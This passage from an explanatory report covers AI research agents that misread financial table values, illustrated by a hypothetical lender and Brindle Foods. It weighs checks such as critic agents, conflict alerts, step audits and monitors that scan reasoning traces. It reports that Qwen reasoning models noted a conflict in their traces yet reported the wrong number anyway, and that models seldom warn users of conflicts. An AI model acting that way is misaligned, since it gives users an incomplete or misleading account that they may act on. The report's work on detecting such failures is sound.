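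Real readers will do worse than this, since a confusing table can mislead both in the same way. The same limit applies to the research system in *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026), where a separate agent checks each finding against the sources the first agent used. The checking agent can catch a finding the sources don't support, but it may accept an error in the sources themselves. A critic trained to find misread table values helped only modestly on financial tables.

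**Developers can require the agent to disclose conflicts.** Models rarely warn users about a conflict on their own, and telling them to verify a result works well for some models and poorly for others. It is safer to have software compare the available values and print both when they differ. For Brindle, the officer might see "feed: 4.3%; accounts: -4.3%". This produces more alerts, many of them about rounding or definitions, and officers may start to ignore them. The comparison also misses an error when no other available value conflicts with it.

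**A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent handled the data properly.** If Brindle's agent misreads thousands as dollars for both revenue and net profit, the margin is still -8,600/200,000, or -4.3%. An officer who checks only the margin won't notice that the agent understated the loss by a factor of 1,000. In *NumTrace*, 37 claims equaled the reference value but failed the binding check. In one case, an agent that needed a limit from Apple's 2022 pay disclosures took it from the 2024 disclosures, and the limit was 50% in both years. Checking the steps takes more work than checking the answer, so a lender might do it for a random sample of correct reports.

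**Doubts in a reasoning trace are not proof either.** The Qwen reasoning models often noted a conflict and reported the wrong number anyway. A monitor that searches traces for such doubts could have flagged most of those cases, but it would work less well on models whose developers release only summaries of the traces. It would also raise some false alarms and miss cases where the agent never doubted the number.

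**An independent source is worth checking when the stakes are high enough.** Of these measures, only this one can reliably catch a plausible number that is wrong at the source, such as a margin with its sign flipped.

A second database may not be independent of the first, because both suppliers may have copied the same faulty record. Before renewing a large credit line, the lender could calculate the margin from accounts that Brindle Foods sends directly. That takes staff time and delays the decision, and it still fails if the accounts are wrong. For small loans, the lender may reasonably decide to accept the risk.
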